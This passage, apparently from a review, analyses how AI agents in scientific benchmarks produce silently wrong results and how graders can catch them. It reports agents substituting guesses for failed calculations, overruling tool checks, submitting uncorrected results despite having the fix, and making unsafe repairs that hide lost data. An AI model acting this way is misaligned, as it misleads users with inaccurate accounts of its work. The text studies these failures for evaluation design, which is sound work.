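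People get this setting wrong even after checking. In the forum thread *HTSeq-count paired-end --stranded=yes gives less counts than --stranded=no*, a user had run a program that infers the strand from the data. About 8% of read pairs had the orientation that matches "yes" and 92% had the other, so the right setting was "reverse". The user wondered whether to go back to "yes", and someone replied that strand-specific data need "yes". Using "yes" would have discarded about nine tenths of the reads. Language models have probably learned from a lot of similar advice.

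### Genome builds and coordinates

A position in the genome is meaningful only for a particular build, a numbered version of the reference sequence. Positions shift between builds as researchers fill gaps and correct mistakes. For example, a mutation in the gene BRAF that is common in melanoma is at position 140,453,136 of chromosome 7 in the human build GRCh37 and at 140,753,336 in its successor, GRCh38. An agent that looks up the old position in a GRCh38 file reads a site 300,200 bases away, outside the gene. It finds no mutation there, and the result looks the same as it would for a patient without the BRAF mutation.

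Some mismatches between genome builds are obvious because one file names the chromosome "chr7" and the other "7", so nothing overlaps. If the names agree, the agent can still do a quick check. Files of genetic variants usually list the reference genome's DNA letter at each position, and the agent can compare it with the letter in the genome file. With the wrong build, a letter matches by chance about a quarter of the time, so ten matches in a row would happen only about once in a million.

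In one OmicsBench task, some agents took gene coordinates from the wrong version of the genome. The agents had no internet access and could use only what was already on the machine. When Shaked and Nagisetty sorted failed attempts by cause, they grouped these with runs that had run out of time. They set the whole group aside as not showing a failure of the agents, although a user would still have received the wrong coordinates.

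Differences in how file formats number positions can cause smaller errors. BED, a common format for regions of the genome, counts from 0 and excludes the end position, while GFF, often used for genes, counts from 1 and includes it. The first ten bases of a chromosome are therefore 0–10 in BED and 1–10 in GFF. An agent that copies GFF numbers into a BED file without subtracting 1 from the start loses the first base of every region.

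An error of one base hardly affects read counts over a region of several thousand bases, but for a single-base variant it excludes the variant itself. A variant at position 500 becomes the region 500–500, which is empty in BED, and an agent that tries to fix this by changing the region to 500–501 gets the neighbouring base instead.

If the region codes for a protein, the same slip is usually easy to notice. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so losing the first letter shifts every triplet after it. Three of the 64 possible triplets mean "stop", and a shifted sequence reaches one after about 21 triplets on average. These stops would almost certainly break a protein of 300 units into fragments.

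### Lists that stop early

Biologists use BLAST to search databases for sequences similar to one they have. Its parameter max_target_seqs limits the number of matching sequences in the output, and many users assumed that setting it to 1 would return the best match. Shah, Nute and colleagues argued in *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows* (2019) that BLAST instead returned the first sufficiently good match it found, so the result depended on the order of sequences in the database.

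Madden, Busby and Ye, who work on BLAST, replied the same year that the critics' example came from a bug, which they had fixed in version 2.8.1, rather than from the parameter's intended behaviour. The critics had therefore also partly misread the setting, but their practical advice is more reliable than their explanation. BLAST applies the limit before it calculates the final scores, so a very small value can still exclude the sequence that would have come first. BLAST now recommends a value of at least 5 and prints a warning below that.

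An agent has an extra reason to ask for one match, because a short output uses less of the model's limited context. Searching again with a limit of several hundred and sorting the matches by score would show whether the top match changes.

BLAST users choose the limit themselves, but other limits are in parts of the system that users never see. Singh and colleagues looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a large collection of wrappers for biological databases and programs. The silent failures they describe meet the first three conditions for silent misuse: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is not good enough for the task, and nobody adequately says so. The agent need not be the cause, however, so they classify each failure by which of seven places it starts in. An API here is the interface through which programs query a database.

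| Where the failure starts | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The resource itself | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| API lacks a function | The ChIP-Atlas website can compare sets of experiments, but the API can't |
| API returns only part | Expression Atlas gives gene activity without the unit |
| Wrapper lacks a function | No wrapper returns AMPSphere's overall statistics, though the API has them |
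| Wrapper passes on only part | The BV-BRC wrapper drops scores for a genome's completeness and contamination |
| Agent can't use the output | None confirmed |
| Agent misreads the output | The agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count |

The misread score is defined as −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. A reader could not tell from the number alone that it is not a count.

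Singh and colleagues checked 15 resources by hand, with 198 test cases, and confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Relatively few began with the agent, which ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. In most cases the agent received incomplete information from a call that looked successful, so a better model would help only if it knew what to suspect.

Singh and colleagues had a language model compare manuals, websites, interfaces and reported bugs for contradictions, and then wrote queries to trigger the suspected failures. The audit's 91 failures therefore show where such problems can arise, but the 46% rate does not measure how often a biologist would meet one in ordinary use.

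An agent can make a false claim from valid but incomplete data. EMDB, a database of structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through the tool returns at most 1,000. Suppose that 4,000 entries match a request. The database sends 1,000 valid records, the wrapper passes them on and marks the call as successful, and the agent counts them and wrongly reports that EMDB has 1,000 matching structures.

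An incomplete list is most misleading when the agent uses it to claim that something is absent. If the 1,000 records are in effect a random quarter of the matches, a given matching structure in the database will be missing from the list three times in four, and the agent may report that it doesn't exist. A total that exactly equals a round limit is a warning sign, and running the search separately for each year would show whether the yearly totals add up to more than 1,000.

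In the audit, the agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable database, but often did not mention that data might have been cut off. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a related problem in which even the strongest models did not retrieve viral sequences accurately enough to build reliable datasets.

A search can also return nothing because of how the agent phrased it. When asked for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", the agent searched for the whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and found nothing. If the agent then reports that no such trials exist, this is silent misuse in the strict sense. A dropped field is primarily an error in the wrapper, but the agent becomes responsible when it claims more than the tool's output supports.

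### How benchmarks label wrong methods

OmicsBench and BixBench3 label failed work, and two of the labels describe errors similar to those in this section. "Method misconfigured" means the agent used a suitable method with materially wrong parameters, comparisons, reference data or filters. "Wrong method substitution" means the agent used a method materially different from the required one.

The most common failures in OmicsBench are choosing far too many or far too few results, such as submitting every gene that passes a threshold when the task asked for a short list. These make up 25% to 71% of all labels, depending on the model and harness. The remaining labels include the two method labels and all other failures, such as missing software and unwritten answers.

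Shaked and Nagisetty also let an algorithm group the failures without fixed labels. It grouped only 42% of the failed attempts. Among those, 10% to 16% had replaced the required procedure with another for every model except Grok 4.3, which often wrote answers from memory. One such replacement was to use uncorrected p-values. If someone tests 20,000 genes at the usual 5% level and no gene truly differs, about 1,000 will pass by chance. The analysis then returns a long list of genes, and the reader has to notice that it is too long.

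In Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), "method misconfigured" was less common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall. Koch and colleagues suggest that this is because an attempt has to get far enough for a method to be misconfigured. The weakest attempts more often stopped early or repeated the same failing command. If that explanation is right, wrong settings should account for a larger share of the remaining errors as agents get stuck less often. Scores still leave plenty of room for both kinds of failure, since Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard in October with an average of 0.523 out of 1.

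Language models assigned all of these labels. For OmicsBench, Claude Opus 5 read the answer key and the failed attempts at 150 of the 662 subtasks. It could give each attempt up to five labels, each supported by a quotation from the record. For BixBench3, GPT-5.5 read a shortened record of each whole attempt and could assign up to ten labels. Both judges were also among the tested models, although Shaked and Nagisetty removed the models' names before the judging.

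Shaked and Nagisetty had Opus 5 label 100 failed attempts twice and compared the results using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They obtained a respectable 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This score measures whether the judge agrees with itself, so a judge that always mistook a wrong reference genome for a misread input would score just as well. Nobody compared the labels with those of human experts, and Koch and colleagues report no reliability test for their own labels.

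The two sets of labels are not directly comparable either. OmicsBench has three extra labels for badly chosen results, and its judge could not add "method misconfigured" when a more specific label covered the same choice. The same mistake could therefore count as a misconfiguration in BixBench3 and as something else in OmicsBench. Both benchmarks also measure departures from a prescribed or published analysis. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a scientifically valid alternative can score badly, so their instructions specify the methods.

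### Correct results that agents discard

An agent can also do the analysis properly and then report something else. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 106 short tasks in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and DNA packaging that help control which genes are active. Each combination tried every task three times. The agents got 68.2% of the answer fields right, but only 31.0% of attempts were fully correct.

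A low rate of fully correct answers is expected when agents' work is partly correct. The answers had about five fields on average, and if each field had an independent 68.2% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 15% of the time. The gap between these figures therefore does not by itself show that agents reach the right result and then abandon it.

Muralidharan and colleagues found better evidence by manually reviewing the transcripts of 25 of the tasks, which showed recurring mistakes such as the wrong statistic, threshold or unit. In seven tasks, GPT-5.5 computed the correct result but did not submit it. In four of these, the correct result appeared in the agent's output before the agent switched to a more familiar default or to what biologists would normally expect. A grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the agent never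 found the correct result.

Some of the other mistakes came from defaults that are reasonable elsewhere. In one type of experiment, researchers add a small, fixed amount of foreign DNA to every sample, then correct each sample's signal by dividing it by the number of foreign reads. The agents had to match those reads to the foreign genome. The task called for a setting that accepts partial matches, but the agents often required each read to match along its whole length, which finds fewer foreign reads. Missing half of them would double the sample's corrected signal, and if the share missed varied between samples, the correction would create false differences between them.

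Agents also made mistakes with DNA methylation, a chemical mark that usually appears at the same site on both strands. The program Bismark lists the two strands in separate rows, and agents sometimes treated the rows as separate sites. Suppose a site has six reads on each strand and the analysis requires at least ten. The site should pass with twelve reads in total, but an analysis that keeps the rows separate discards both, and the site disappears from the results. Counting the sites before and after merging the strands would reveal the mistake.

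LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes a similar pattern in longer tasks, where agents often found correct intermediate results but still got the final answer wrong. Failed runs scored 58.7% on a checklist of intermediate steps, compared with 75.9% for successful runs. This is not fully independent confirmation, because LatchBio also produced EpiBench and language models graded the checklist.

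## Misread errors, ignored warnings and failed calculations

Scientific programs often report that something has gone wrong. An agent can still make a silent error if it misreads, ignores or suppresses the report.

### What a program reports when it stops

When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. The program may also print messages and write files, and the agent sees only what the wrapper passes on.

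| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status | 0 after a finished run | The program may have run out of attempts and stopped normally |
| Error message | A file is missing | A wrapper can return the message as ordinary text, like a result |
| Warning | A setting is unusually small | It is easy to lose among hundreds of harmless warnings |
| Convergence report | The change in energy at each cycle | A calculation can converge to the wrong state |
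| Missing output | An empty results file | The next program may accept the empty file |

The exit status is the easiest signal for a harness to check, but it is weak evidence that the scientific result is correct. A failure status can also get lost when commands are chained, because a Linux shell normally returns only the status of the last command. If a program crashes halfway through sending its output to a compression program, the compression program compresses the partial output and returns 0.

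A common failure in quantum chemistry is a job that ends normally without a valid result. To find a molecule's energy, PySCF, one of the packages Liu and colleagues gave the agents in Crucible, starts with a guess at how the electrons are distributed. It works out the electric field they produce, recalculates the distribution in that field, and repeats until the calculation converges, meaning that another cycle hardly changes the energy. If that hasn't happened after 50 cycles, PySCF by default stops, prints that the calculation has not converged, and prints the last energy anyway. Unless the script handles this case, it ends with exit status 0.

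Suppose that in the last cycles the energy alternates between −230.144 and −230.152 hartree, the program's unit. A hartree is 627.5 kcal/mol, so the two values differ by 5 kcal/mol, five times the error that Crucible allows in a reaction energy, even though the difference is only 0.0035%. Either value would be believable for a molecule about the size of benzene. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because the converged energy may be lower than both.

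A careful user would see the line about convergence. Even without it, the log shows that the run used all 50 cycles and that the energy was still jumping at the end. The user would then try a better starting guess or an option that damps the jumps. PySCF stores the energy and the convergence flag separately, so an agent that reads only the energy will miss the problem.

### An error message taken for content

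An agent can also receive a clear sign of failure and treat it as data. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, built an agent that finds equations and fits them to measurements or calculated data. In one test, it had to retrieve a published paper and extract Kuhn's equation, which relates the energy gap of a chain-like molecule to its length:

energy gap = h²(N + 1) / 8mL² + V₀(1 − 1/N)

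Here N is the number of electrons shared along the chain, L is the chain's length, h and m are physical constants, and V₀ is the number to be fitted.

When the agent ran on GPT-5, the PDF reader reported that it had extracted one character. The agent recognised this as a failure, switched to the web version of the paper and found the complete equation. When it ran on GPT-4, it treated the error message as valid content and ended up with an equation that lacked the factor (1 − 1/N).

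The error barely changed the quality of the fit. R² was 0.9764 for the incomplete equation and 0.9770 for the complete one, because a small change in V₀ makes up for most of the missing factor. A user would have had to compare the equation with the paper to find the error.

GPT-4's agent may not have fitted the equation it reported. Its value of V₀, 1.5996 electronvolts, is identical to the one it got in an earlier test, where it had recalled a slightly different equation from memory. In that test, GPT-5's agent had fitted the same data with the equation that GPT-4's agent later reported, and got 1.5809. The same equation and data should give the same value, so either GPT-4's agent used its remembered equation again or one of the published entries is wrong.

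GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its mistake is weak evidence of how current models behave. The newer models in the rest of this section usually understood the messages better but did not always act on them.

### Anomalies in the agent's own output

Some calculations give bad results without any message. Zhang and colleagues found this in a CompMat-Bench workflow on chromium nitride, whose chromium atoms act as small magnets. The agent has to calculate the energies of waves that travel through these magnets, starting with a DFT calculation.

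DFT describes electrons as spread through the whole crystal. The agent uses another program, Wannier90, to re-express them as Wannier functions, which are compact and centred on particular atoms. It then uses these functions to derive the exchange constants, which measure how strongly pairs of atomic magnets are coupled. The exchange constants determine the wave energies.

Wannier90 prints the spread of the Wannier functions, a measure of how far they extend. It also reports whether disentanglement, the step that picks out the relevant electron states, has converged. In the runs that passed, the spreads were 25 to 28 Å². Nine of the 15 failed runs had unsuitable settings, and in each of these either the spread reached 105 to 215 Å² or disentanglement did not converge.

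A function that extends over several atoms can't be assigned to just one of them, so the calculated coupling between two atoms loses its meaning. The exchange constants in these runs were off by as much as 116%. An error above 100% means that a constant has either more than doubled or changed sign, and the sign determines whether the two atoms' magnetic moments tend to point the same way.

In all nine runs, the agent received output that contained the anomaly but went on to the next stage without correcting the settings. Wannier90 did not stop, because a large spread does not count as an error in the program. An experienced user would change the settings and see whether the spread fell, or check that the Wannier functions reproduce the electron energies from the original DFT calculation.

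These failures came from an analysis of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, passed all 24 of their workflow runs when the prompt explained the method, including three runs each on chromium nitride. With less guidance, each failed three of 24 runs.

Other anomalies need less expertise to spot. In a Crucible task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote the structure of the compound 2,6-dimethylmorpholine from memory and passed it to a tool, which returned the formula C₇H₁₅N. Every morpholine contains oxygen, and this formula has none. The agent did not notice that it had described a different compound, and it used the wrong structure in both places where 2,6-dimethylmorpholine appeared.

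### Filling a gap with a guess

Sometimes the agent detects that a calculation has failed and invents a substitute for the missing number. Crucible has several examples, and its design makes such substitutions likely.

The benchmark has 1,078 tasks, which range from designing molecules and planning their synthesis to simulating them and interpreting measurements. The agents have 75 specialised tools, and fixed programs grade their submissions. For most quantum-chemistry tasks, an agent gets 5, 10 or 30 minutes of computing time. When the time runs out, the calculation tools stop working and the agent can only submit an answer, and it scores 0 if it submits nothing.

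In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy difference between two shapes of the same molecule. It planned to combine eight calculations to estimate the result of a single one that needed much more computation. The tool rejected four of the eight because they would have exceeded the time limit. The agent recognised that the remaining results were not enough. It estimated the missing energy of one shape by scaling the correction for the other, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference answer.

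Such an estimate is risky because the answer is a small difference between two large numbers. If the true corrections for the two shapes are c₁ and c₂, and the agent replaces c₂ with k × c₁, then

error = k × c₁ − c₂

If both corrections are close to 100 kcal/mol, a scaling factor that is off by 2% shifts the answer by 2 kcal/mol, which is about the size of the error here.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash had five minutes to compare the energies of two molecules and started with the most computationally demanding calculations. The first ran out of time and the second never started. With no computed energies, the agent added up rough estimates for the chemical bonds and submitted +7.0 kcal/mol. The reference answer was −4.8, so the sign was wrong too. Because the task asked for only one number, a user could not tell from the answer that it came from rough estimates.

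In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro calculated a reaction barrier for a negative ion without diffuse functions, the same mistake described earlier for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. Unlike Nemotron's calculations, some of DeepSeek's later ones ran out of time. The agent noticed the missing functions only after these failures, and then said that its result could be well off. It submitted −12.72 kcal/mol, and the reference answer was −2.7.

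Better planning can prevent the gap. GLM-5.3 started a similar task with quick calculations, then timed one slower calculation, which took 58 seconds, before committing to more. All ten calculations finished within 573 of the 600 seconds available, and its answer was 0.64 kcal/mol from the reference.

### Overruling a check

In other Crucible cases, the agent received the result of a check but rejected it. One task, in which only the first choice counted, was to identify an unknown compound from its measured spectrum and molecular formula. A tool reported that the structure Qwen3.8-Flash-Next preferred had a different formula, which ruled it out. The agent still ranked that structure first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second.

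Seven of the design tasks had contradictory requirements that no molecule could meet, so the correct response was to submit a null answer. The agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met.

In one case, GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a cofactor, a small molecule bound to a protein, moved relative to that protein in a simulation. In such simulations, an atom that leaves the box on one side re-enters on the other, so a protein near the edge can appear in two pieces. The agent noticed this when it found neighbouring atoms of the protein's backbone more than 140 Å apart instead of about 4 Å. It called this a critical finding, joined the pieces and repeated the analysis. The largest measured movement fell from about 2.3 nanometres to 0.23.

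The agent diagnosed the problem, fixed it and saved the right answer in a second file, but then submitted the uncorrected result. It reasoned that the benchmark's reference script might not have made the correction, when in fact the script had. A user relying on the submitted result would have had a tenfold error.

Liu and colleagues counted 9,587 answers below full marks across the 14 models, but not all were chemical errors. For example, some agents proposed valid synthesis routes that differed from the patent and still failed. The individual cases are therefore better evidence of overruled checks than the overall failure count. The cases provide no direct evidence about the strongest closed models, which Crucible did not test.

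### Repairs that hide the fault

An agent's response to an error can make the underlying problem harder to find. Suppose a download stops early, leaving a file of sequencing reads that ends in the middle of a read, and the next program crashes. The agent can delete the broken read and restart the pipeline, which will then finish. But if only a quarter of the file arrived, the sample has lost three quarters of its reads. Rescaling the counts hides the loss, as it can with a wrong strand setting, but their relative scatter has doubled.

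This is an unsafe repair, a fix that lets a broken pipeline finish while its data remain invalid. The safe response is to stop and ask for the complete file. The fix described earlier, which deleted the event driving an underground-flow simulation, was also an unsafe repair.

*FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark by Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs, tests for unsafe repairs in bioinformatics. It uses fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something to see how the agent responds. Cribbs, writing as acribbs in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, gives three of the faults: a truncated file of reads, an empty input file, and paired reads sent to a command meant for single reads. An agent can fix the last of these by changing the command, but no change to the pipeline will bring back missing data. (Fa and colleagues also gave agents corrupted inputs.)

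Kurjan and Cribbs ran 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google three times each. They scored fault recovery separately from planning a pipeline and interpreting its results. When a fault was impossible to fix, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly refused to continue in 75% of cases and made no unsafe repairs. Other models did much worse:

| Model | Unsafe repairs when the fault was unfixable |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
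| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% |
| o4-mini | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% |
| o3 | 50% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 trials per model, such as four faults tried three times each. If that is the sample size, the difference between 42% and 50% is a single trial, and a model with no unsafe repairs in 12 trials could still make them around 20% of the time. The gap between Opus 4.7 and the other models is more convincing than the order of those others.

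A refusal rate also needs to be compared with how often the model refuses to repair faults that can be fixed. A model that stopped at every fault would never make an unsafe repair, but it would be useless as a repair tool.

Cribbs concludes that safety does not emerge from capability, partly because models built for extended reasoning were among the least safe. The published rates support this only weakly. Three of the four models with high rates, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, while Opus 4.7 was among the newest in the test. None of the 23 models is newer than the first half of 2026, so the rates may not hold for current models.

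A more robust finding is that the models' ability to decline unanswerable questions evidently does not carry over to stopping jobs that cannot succeed. When Kurjan and Cribbs asked questions that the available evidence could not answer, every model correctly declined, but many of the same models tried to repair pipelines that were just as hopeless.

Many repairs are harmless, so forbidding all of them would be too strict. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, an agent may safely correct a malformed command or a wrong file path, but a repair becomes a scientific decision when it changes the genome build, a quality threshold or the comparison being made. By that standard, deleting one broken read is harmless only if the rest of the file is complete, which the agent has to check first.

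### Why agents carry on

Zhang and colleagues speculate that the agents lack tacit knowledge. Researchers learn what a healthy Wannier spread looks like by running many calculations, but few write it down, so language models may rarely see it in training. This is consistent with their finding that, on six tasks, agents running on different models made the same mistake as each other. For example, they looked for files ending in "up" and "dn" when the program uses the endings "1" and "2". Muralidharan and colleagues also found that agents failed when a task required judgement specific to the type of experiment.

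Missing knowledge cannot explain every case. The agent that joined the broken protein knew what was wrong and how to fix it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro knew its results were insufficient, and agents submitted molecules they had just judged impossible.

Pressure to deliver an answer explains these cases better. Most Crucible tasks give no credit for a missing answer, so guessing is the best strategy. Training that rewards finished tasks could also teach agents to guess. But Crucible's scoring alone can't explain what the agents did on the impossible design tasks, where a null answer would have earned full marks. Either they did not trust their own conclusion, or their habit of submitting something was stronger than the incentive.

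Poor error messages are a third possibility. The software usage errors in CompMat-Bench mentioned earlier all came from tasks where agents received no messages. In the workflows, the same three models did see messages, and none of their 50 failures was a software usage error. However, 38 were scientific errors, which programs rarely report.

Better messages might also help with some of these failures. *NeuDiff Agent*, a system for analysing crystals with neutrons, stops the workflow when a check fails and reports the reason, the inputs or outputs that caused it, and what to do next. A similar check on the Wannier spread could have stopped the chromium nitride runs. But a clear message is not always enough, since the tool in the compound-identification task stated plainly that the formula was wrong.

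The explanations probably apply to different cases, and an experiment could separate them. An evaluator could save the chromium nitride runs at the point where Wannier90 has just printed a bad spread, and continue each one several times under different conditions:

| Change to the run | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Add a note on what spreads are normal | The agent lacked the knowledge |
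| Give credit for reporting that no valid result is available | The agent felt it had to deliver an answer |
| Print the same spread in a prominent warning, without a normal range | The agent overlooked the number |

The evaluator should also show the log to the same model in a fresh conversation and ask whether anything looks wrong. If the model identifies the bad spread there but ignores it during the job, it is failing to use knowledge it has. Some of the saved runs should have normal spreads, because otherwise a change that made the agent stop every time would look like a success.

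## Designing tasks and graders that catch plausible wrong results

An agent that continues despite a bad Wannier spread still submits an answer, and an evaluation catches the error only if the grader can distinguish that answer from a good one. The evaluator therefore needs to know both that the grader passes the correct answer and that it fails the wrong answers agents are likely to give. If someone can compute a reference answer, the most direct way to check this is to make the likely mistakes on purpose and grade the results.

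### Seeding known misuses

Suppose the task is to calculate the energy of a reaction in water. The reference answer is −4.2 kcal/mol, and the grader accepts anything within 1.0 kcal/mol of it, a margin that chemists often call chemical accuracy. The evaluator can test the task and the grader in four steps:

1. List the likely misuses of the software.
2. Run the reference workflow once with each misuse, changing nothing else, and record how far the answer moves.
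3. Keep the task if the shifts clearly exceed the tolerance plus the numerical noise, which is the amount by which repeated correct runs differ.
4. Submit the wrong results to the grader and count how many pass.

Manuals are a good source for the list because they state the defaults. Transcripts of earlier runs are also a good source. The table uses invented numbers to show how eight misuses might turn out.

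| Seeded misuse | Answer (kcal/mol) | Shift | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilojoules reported as kilocalories | −17.6 | −13.4 | Fails it |
| Wrong spin multiplicity | +18.8 | +23.0 | Fails it |
| Energy taken from an unconverged run | +0.8 | +5.0 | Fails it |
| No diffuse functions | −7.9 | −3.7 | Fails it |
| Water left out | −1.3 | +2.9 | Fails it |
| No van der Waals correction | −2.1 | +2.1 | Fails it |
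| Energies subtracted in the wrong order | +4.2 | +8.4 | Passes it |
| Integration grid too coarse | −3.6 | +0.6 | Passes it |

The two misuses that pass do so for different reasons. DFT programs add up part of the energy over a grid of points in space. The coarse grid shifts the total by less than the tolerance, so step 3 already shows that this task can't detect it. The reversed subtraction shifts the answer by 8.4 and should fail easily, but this grader has a bug, found only in step 4, that drops the minus sign before comparing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a probable case of the same bug in a published set of bioinformatics tasks.

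Two of the eight misuses passed, so the false acceptance rate is 25%. This estimate is very rough because there were so few misuses, and its 95% confidence interval is 3% to 65%. If 20 out of 80 had passed, the interval would be 16% to 36%.

Even that interval is valid only if the seeded misuses are a random sample of agents' errors, and they are not. If half of the silent errors on this task were reversed subtractions, which the grader misses, it would pass at least half of the silently wrong runs. Weighting each misuse by how often it appears in agents' transcripts would help.

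The rate depends on the user's purpose because validity does. For someone who needs only chemical accuracy, the coarse grid is harmless and doesn't belong in the count, which leaves one pass in seven, or 14%.

Noise matters most in molecular dynamics, where every run gives a slightly different answer. Suppose a misuse shifts the average answer by 1.1 kcal/mol, individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 kcal/mol, and the grader accepts errors of up to 1 kcal/mol. About three in ten wrong runs will then pass. Someone who tests the grader on only one wrong run could easily conclude that it always catches the misuse.

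The evaluator can fix the minus sign, and can either choose a molecule that is more sensitive to the grid or check the grid setting directly. All eight misuses should then fail, but this is limited evidence that the grader will catch others, because the evaluator has tuned it to these eight. A better test uses misuses that the evaluator held back while repairing the grader. Even if eight fresh misuses all fail, the true pass rate for misuses could be as high as 37%.

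Testing one misuse at a time also misses errors that mostly cancel. In the table, leaving out the diffuse functions lowers the answer by 3.7 and leaving out the water raises it by 2.9. If the two shifts add, an agent that makes both mistakes reports −5.0 and passes.

A grader that failed everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero, so the evaluator should also submit valid results, preferably produced with a different program or method. The share of these that the grader fails estimates its false rejection rate.

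### What the grader can examine

A grader doesn't have to rely on the final number.

| What the grader examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The final number | Any misuse that moves the answer beyond the tolerance | Small shifts, errors that cancel, lucky guesses |
| The settings in force, including defaults | An unsuitable or missing setting, even if nobody runs the job | Failed runs, misread output, mistakes in the later analysis |
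| The files produced | Empty, incomplete or inconsistent files | Wrong values in well-formed files |
| The response to an injected fault | Unsafe repairs and ignored errors | Any fault that nobody thought to inject |

These methods complement each other. In the invented example, checking the settings would catch the coarse grid, which can't be detected from the number. The same check would pass the run that didn't converge, because every setting could be correct. Injected faults, such as the truncated files in FlowBench, test whether an agent knows when to stop, but they don't show how often it picks a bad default in an ordinary job.

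Checking settings is especially practical when a calculation takes a lot of compute, because the grader needs only the input files. But the evaluator has to know in advance which settings matter, and for a material that few people have studied, working that out may be as hard as the task itself.

### How CompMat-Bench grades settings and results

Zhang and colleagues designed CompMat-Bench to use this advantage. They took 94 tasks from 15 published materials studies and reproduced the relevant calculations, running each computationally demanding simulation once. In 30 tasks the agent prepares the input for such a simulation, and in 29 it analyses output from the researchers' own runs. In the other 35 the calculation is light enough for the agent to run.

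The task designers use their own results as the reference answers instead of the published ones. The two sometimes differ, mostly because the papers leave out some of the inputs, so an agent can't rely on remembering the number from a paper.

For input files, the grader checks the value that the simulation program would use, which is the default if the agent leaves a line out. An agent can therefore omit a line whose default is correct and still pass, whereas a grader that only compared the text of two input files would fail it. The check still catches an agent that omits the van der Waals correction for a bilayer, because the default is wrong there.

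The 94 tasks have 1,191 checks in total:

| Kind of check | Number | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 696 | A value within a tolerance, or above or below a limit |
| Physical equivalence | 192 | Anything physically the same as the reference |
| Subset | 184 | A file with the decisive settings and no forbidden ones |
| Exact match | 105 | One correct value, such as a count or a sign |
| Other | 14 | A fixed order, procedure or syntax |

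Most of these kinds exist so that the grader can accept valid alternatives. DFT programs build the electrons' wave functions from simpler waves, up to a cutoff energy set by the user. A higher cutoff takes more computing time and gives a better converged result. If the reference used 500 electronvolts and the agent chose 600, an exact comparison would reject the more careful calculation, so the grader sets only a minimum.

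Moving every atom in a repeating crystal by the same amount changes all the coordinates but leaves the crystal physically the same. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that recognises such shifts. Subset checks ignore settings that don't affect the physical claim. For example, a task checks whether the calculation allows for electron spin only if the material is magnetic. An answer that differs from the reference can pass 90% of the checks.

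A subset check can't catch a misuse in a setting that the designers considered unimportant. The default tolerance also lets small errors through, because it accepts any value within 10% of the reference. For one energy in chromium nitride, where the reference is 6.1272 millielectronvolts, it accepts anything from 5.51 to 6.74. A 10% tolerance would catch the exchange constants that were off by 116%, but it would miss a misuse that shifted the energy by 5%. Percentage tolerances also work badly when the reference is near zero, because 10% of it may be smaller than the noise.

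Each task has between 1 and 55 checks, with a median of 12, and an agent must pass all of them to pass the task. Adding checks makes a wrong run less likely to pass, but it also makes a valid run more likely to fail. If each check wrongly failed 1% of valid runs, independently of the others, a task with 12 checks would fail 11% of valid runs and a task with 55 checks would fail 42%.

A researcher with a PhD in a related field reviewed each task and asked, among other things, whether an essentially correct answer could fail. Zhang and colleagues found and fixed several tasks where this happened while analysing failures, and they acknowledge that others may remain. They looked less systematically for wrong answers that pass. They don't report testing the graders on deliberate misuses of the software, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

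### What the CompMat-Bench scores measure

Zhang and colleagues also joined related tasks into eight workflows, in which the agent runs every calculation itself within five hours. Each prompt has a full version that explains the method and a reduced version that leaves out guidance the grader doesn't check. Seven models attempted each workflow three times with each version.

| Model | Single tasks passed, full guidance (of 94) | Workflow runs passed, full guidance (of 24) | Workflow runs passed, reduced guidance (of 24) |
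|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84 | 19 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64 | 13 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | – | – |

Pass rates on single tasks run from 62.8% to 97.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a strong model, had the lowest rate mainly because it ran out of time. It didn't finish 34 of its 35 failed tasks within the one-hour limit. With 2.5 hours for those tasks, it passed 86 tasks in total.

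On silent misuse, Gemini 4 Carbon's result is among the best, since it got 59 of the 60 tasks it finished within the hour right. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher overall, but 26 of its 32 failures were errors in its work, such as wrong physics, invalid input or a missing field, and at most six were timeouts. As with MDGYM, an evaluation of silent misuse should count missing answers and wrong answers separately.

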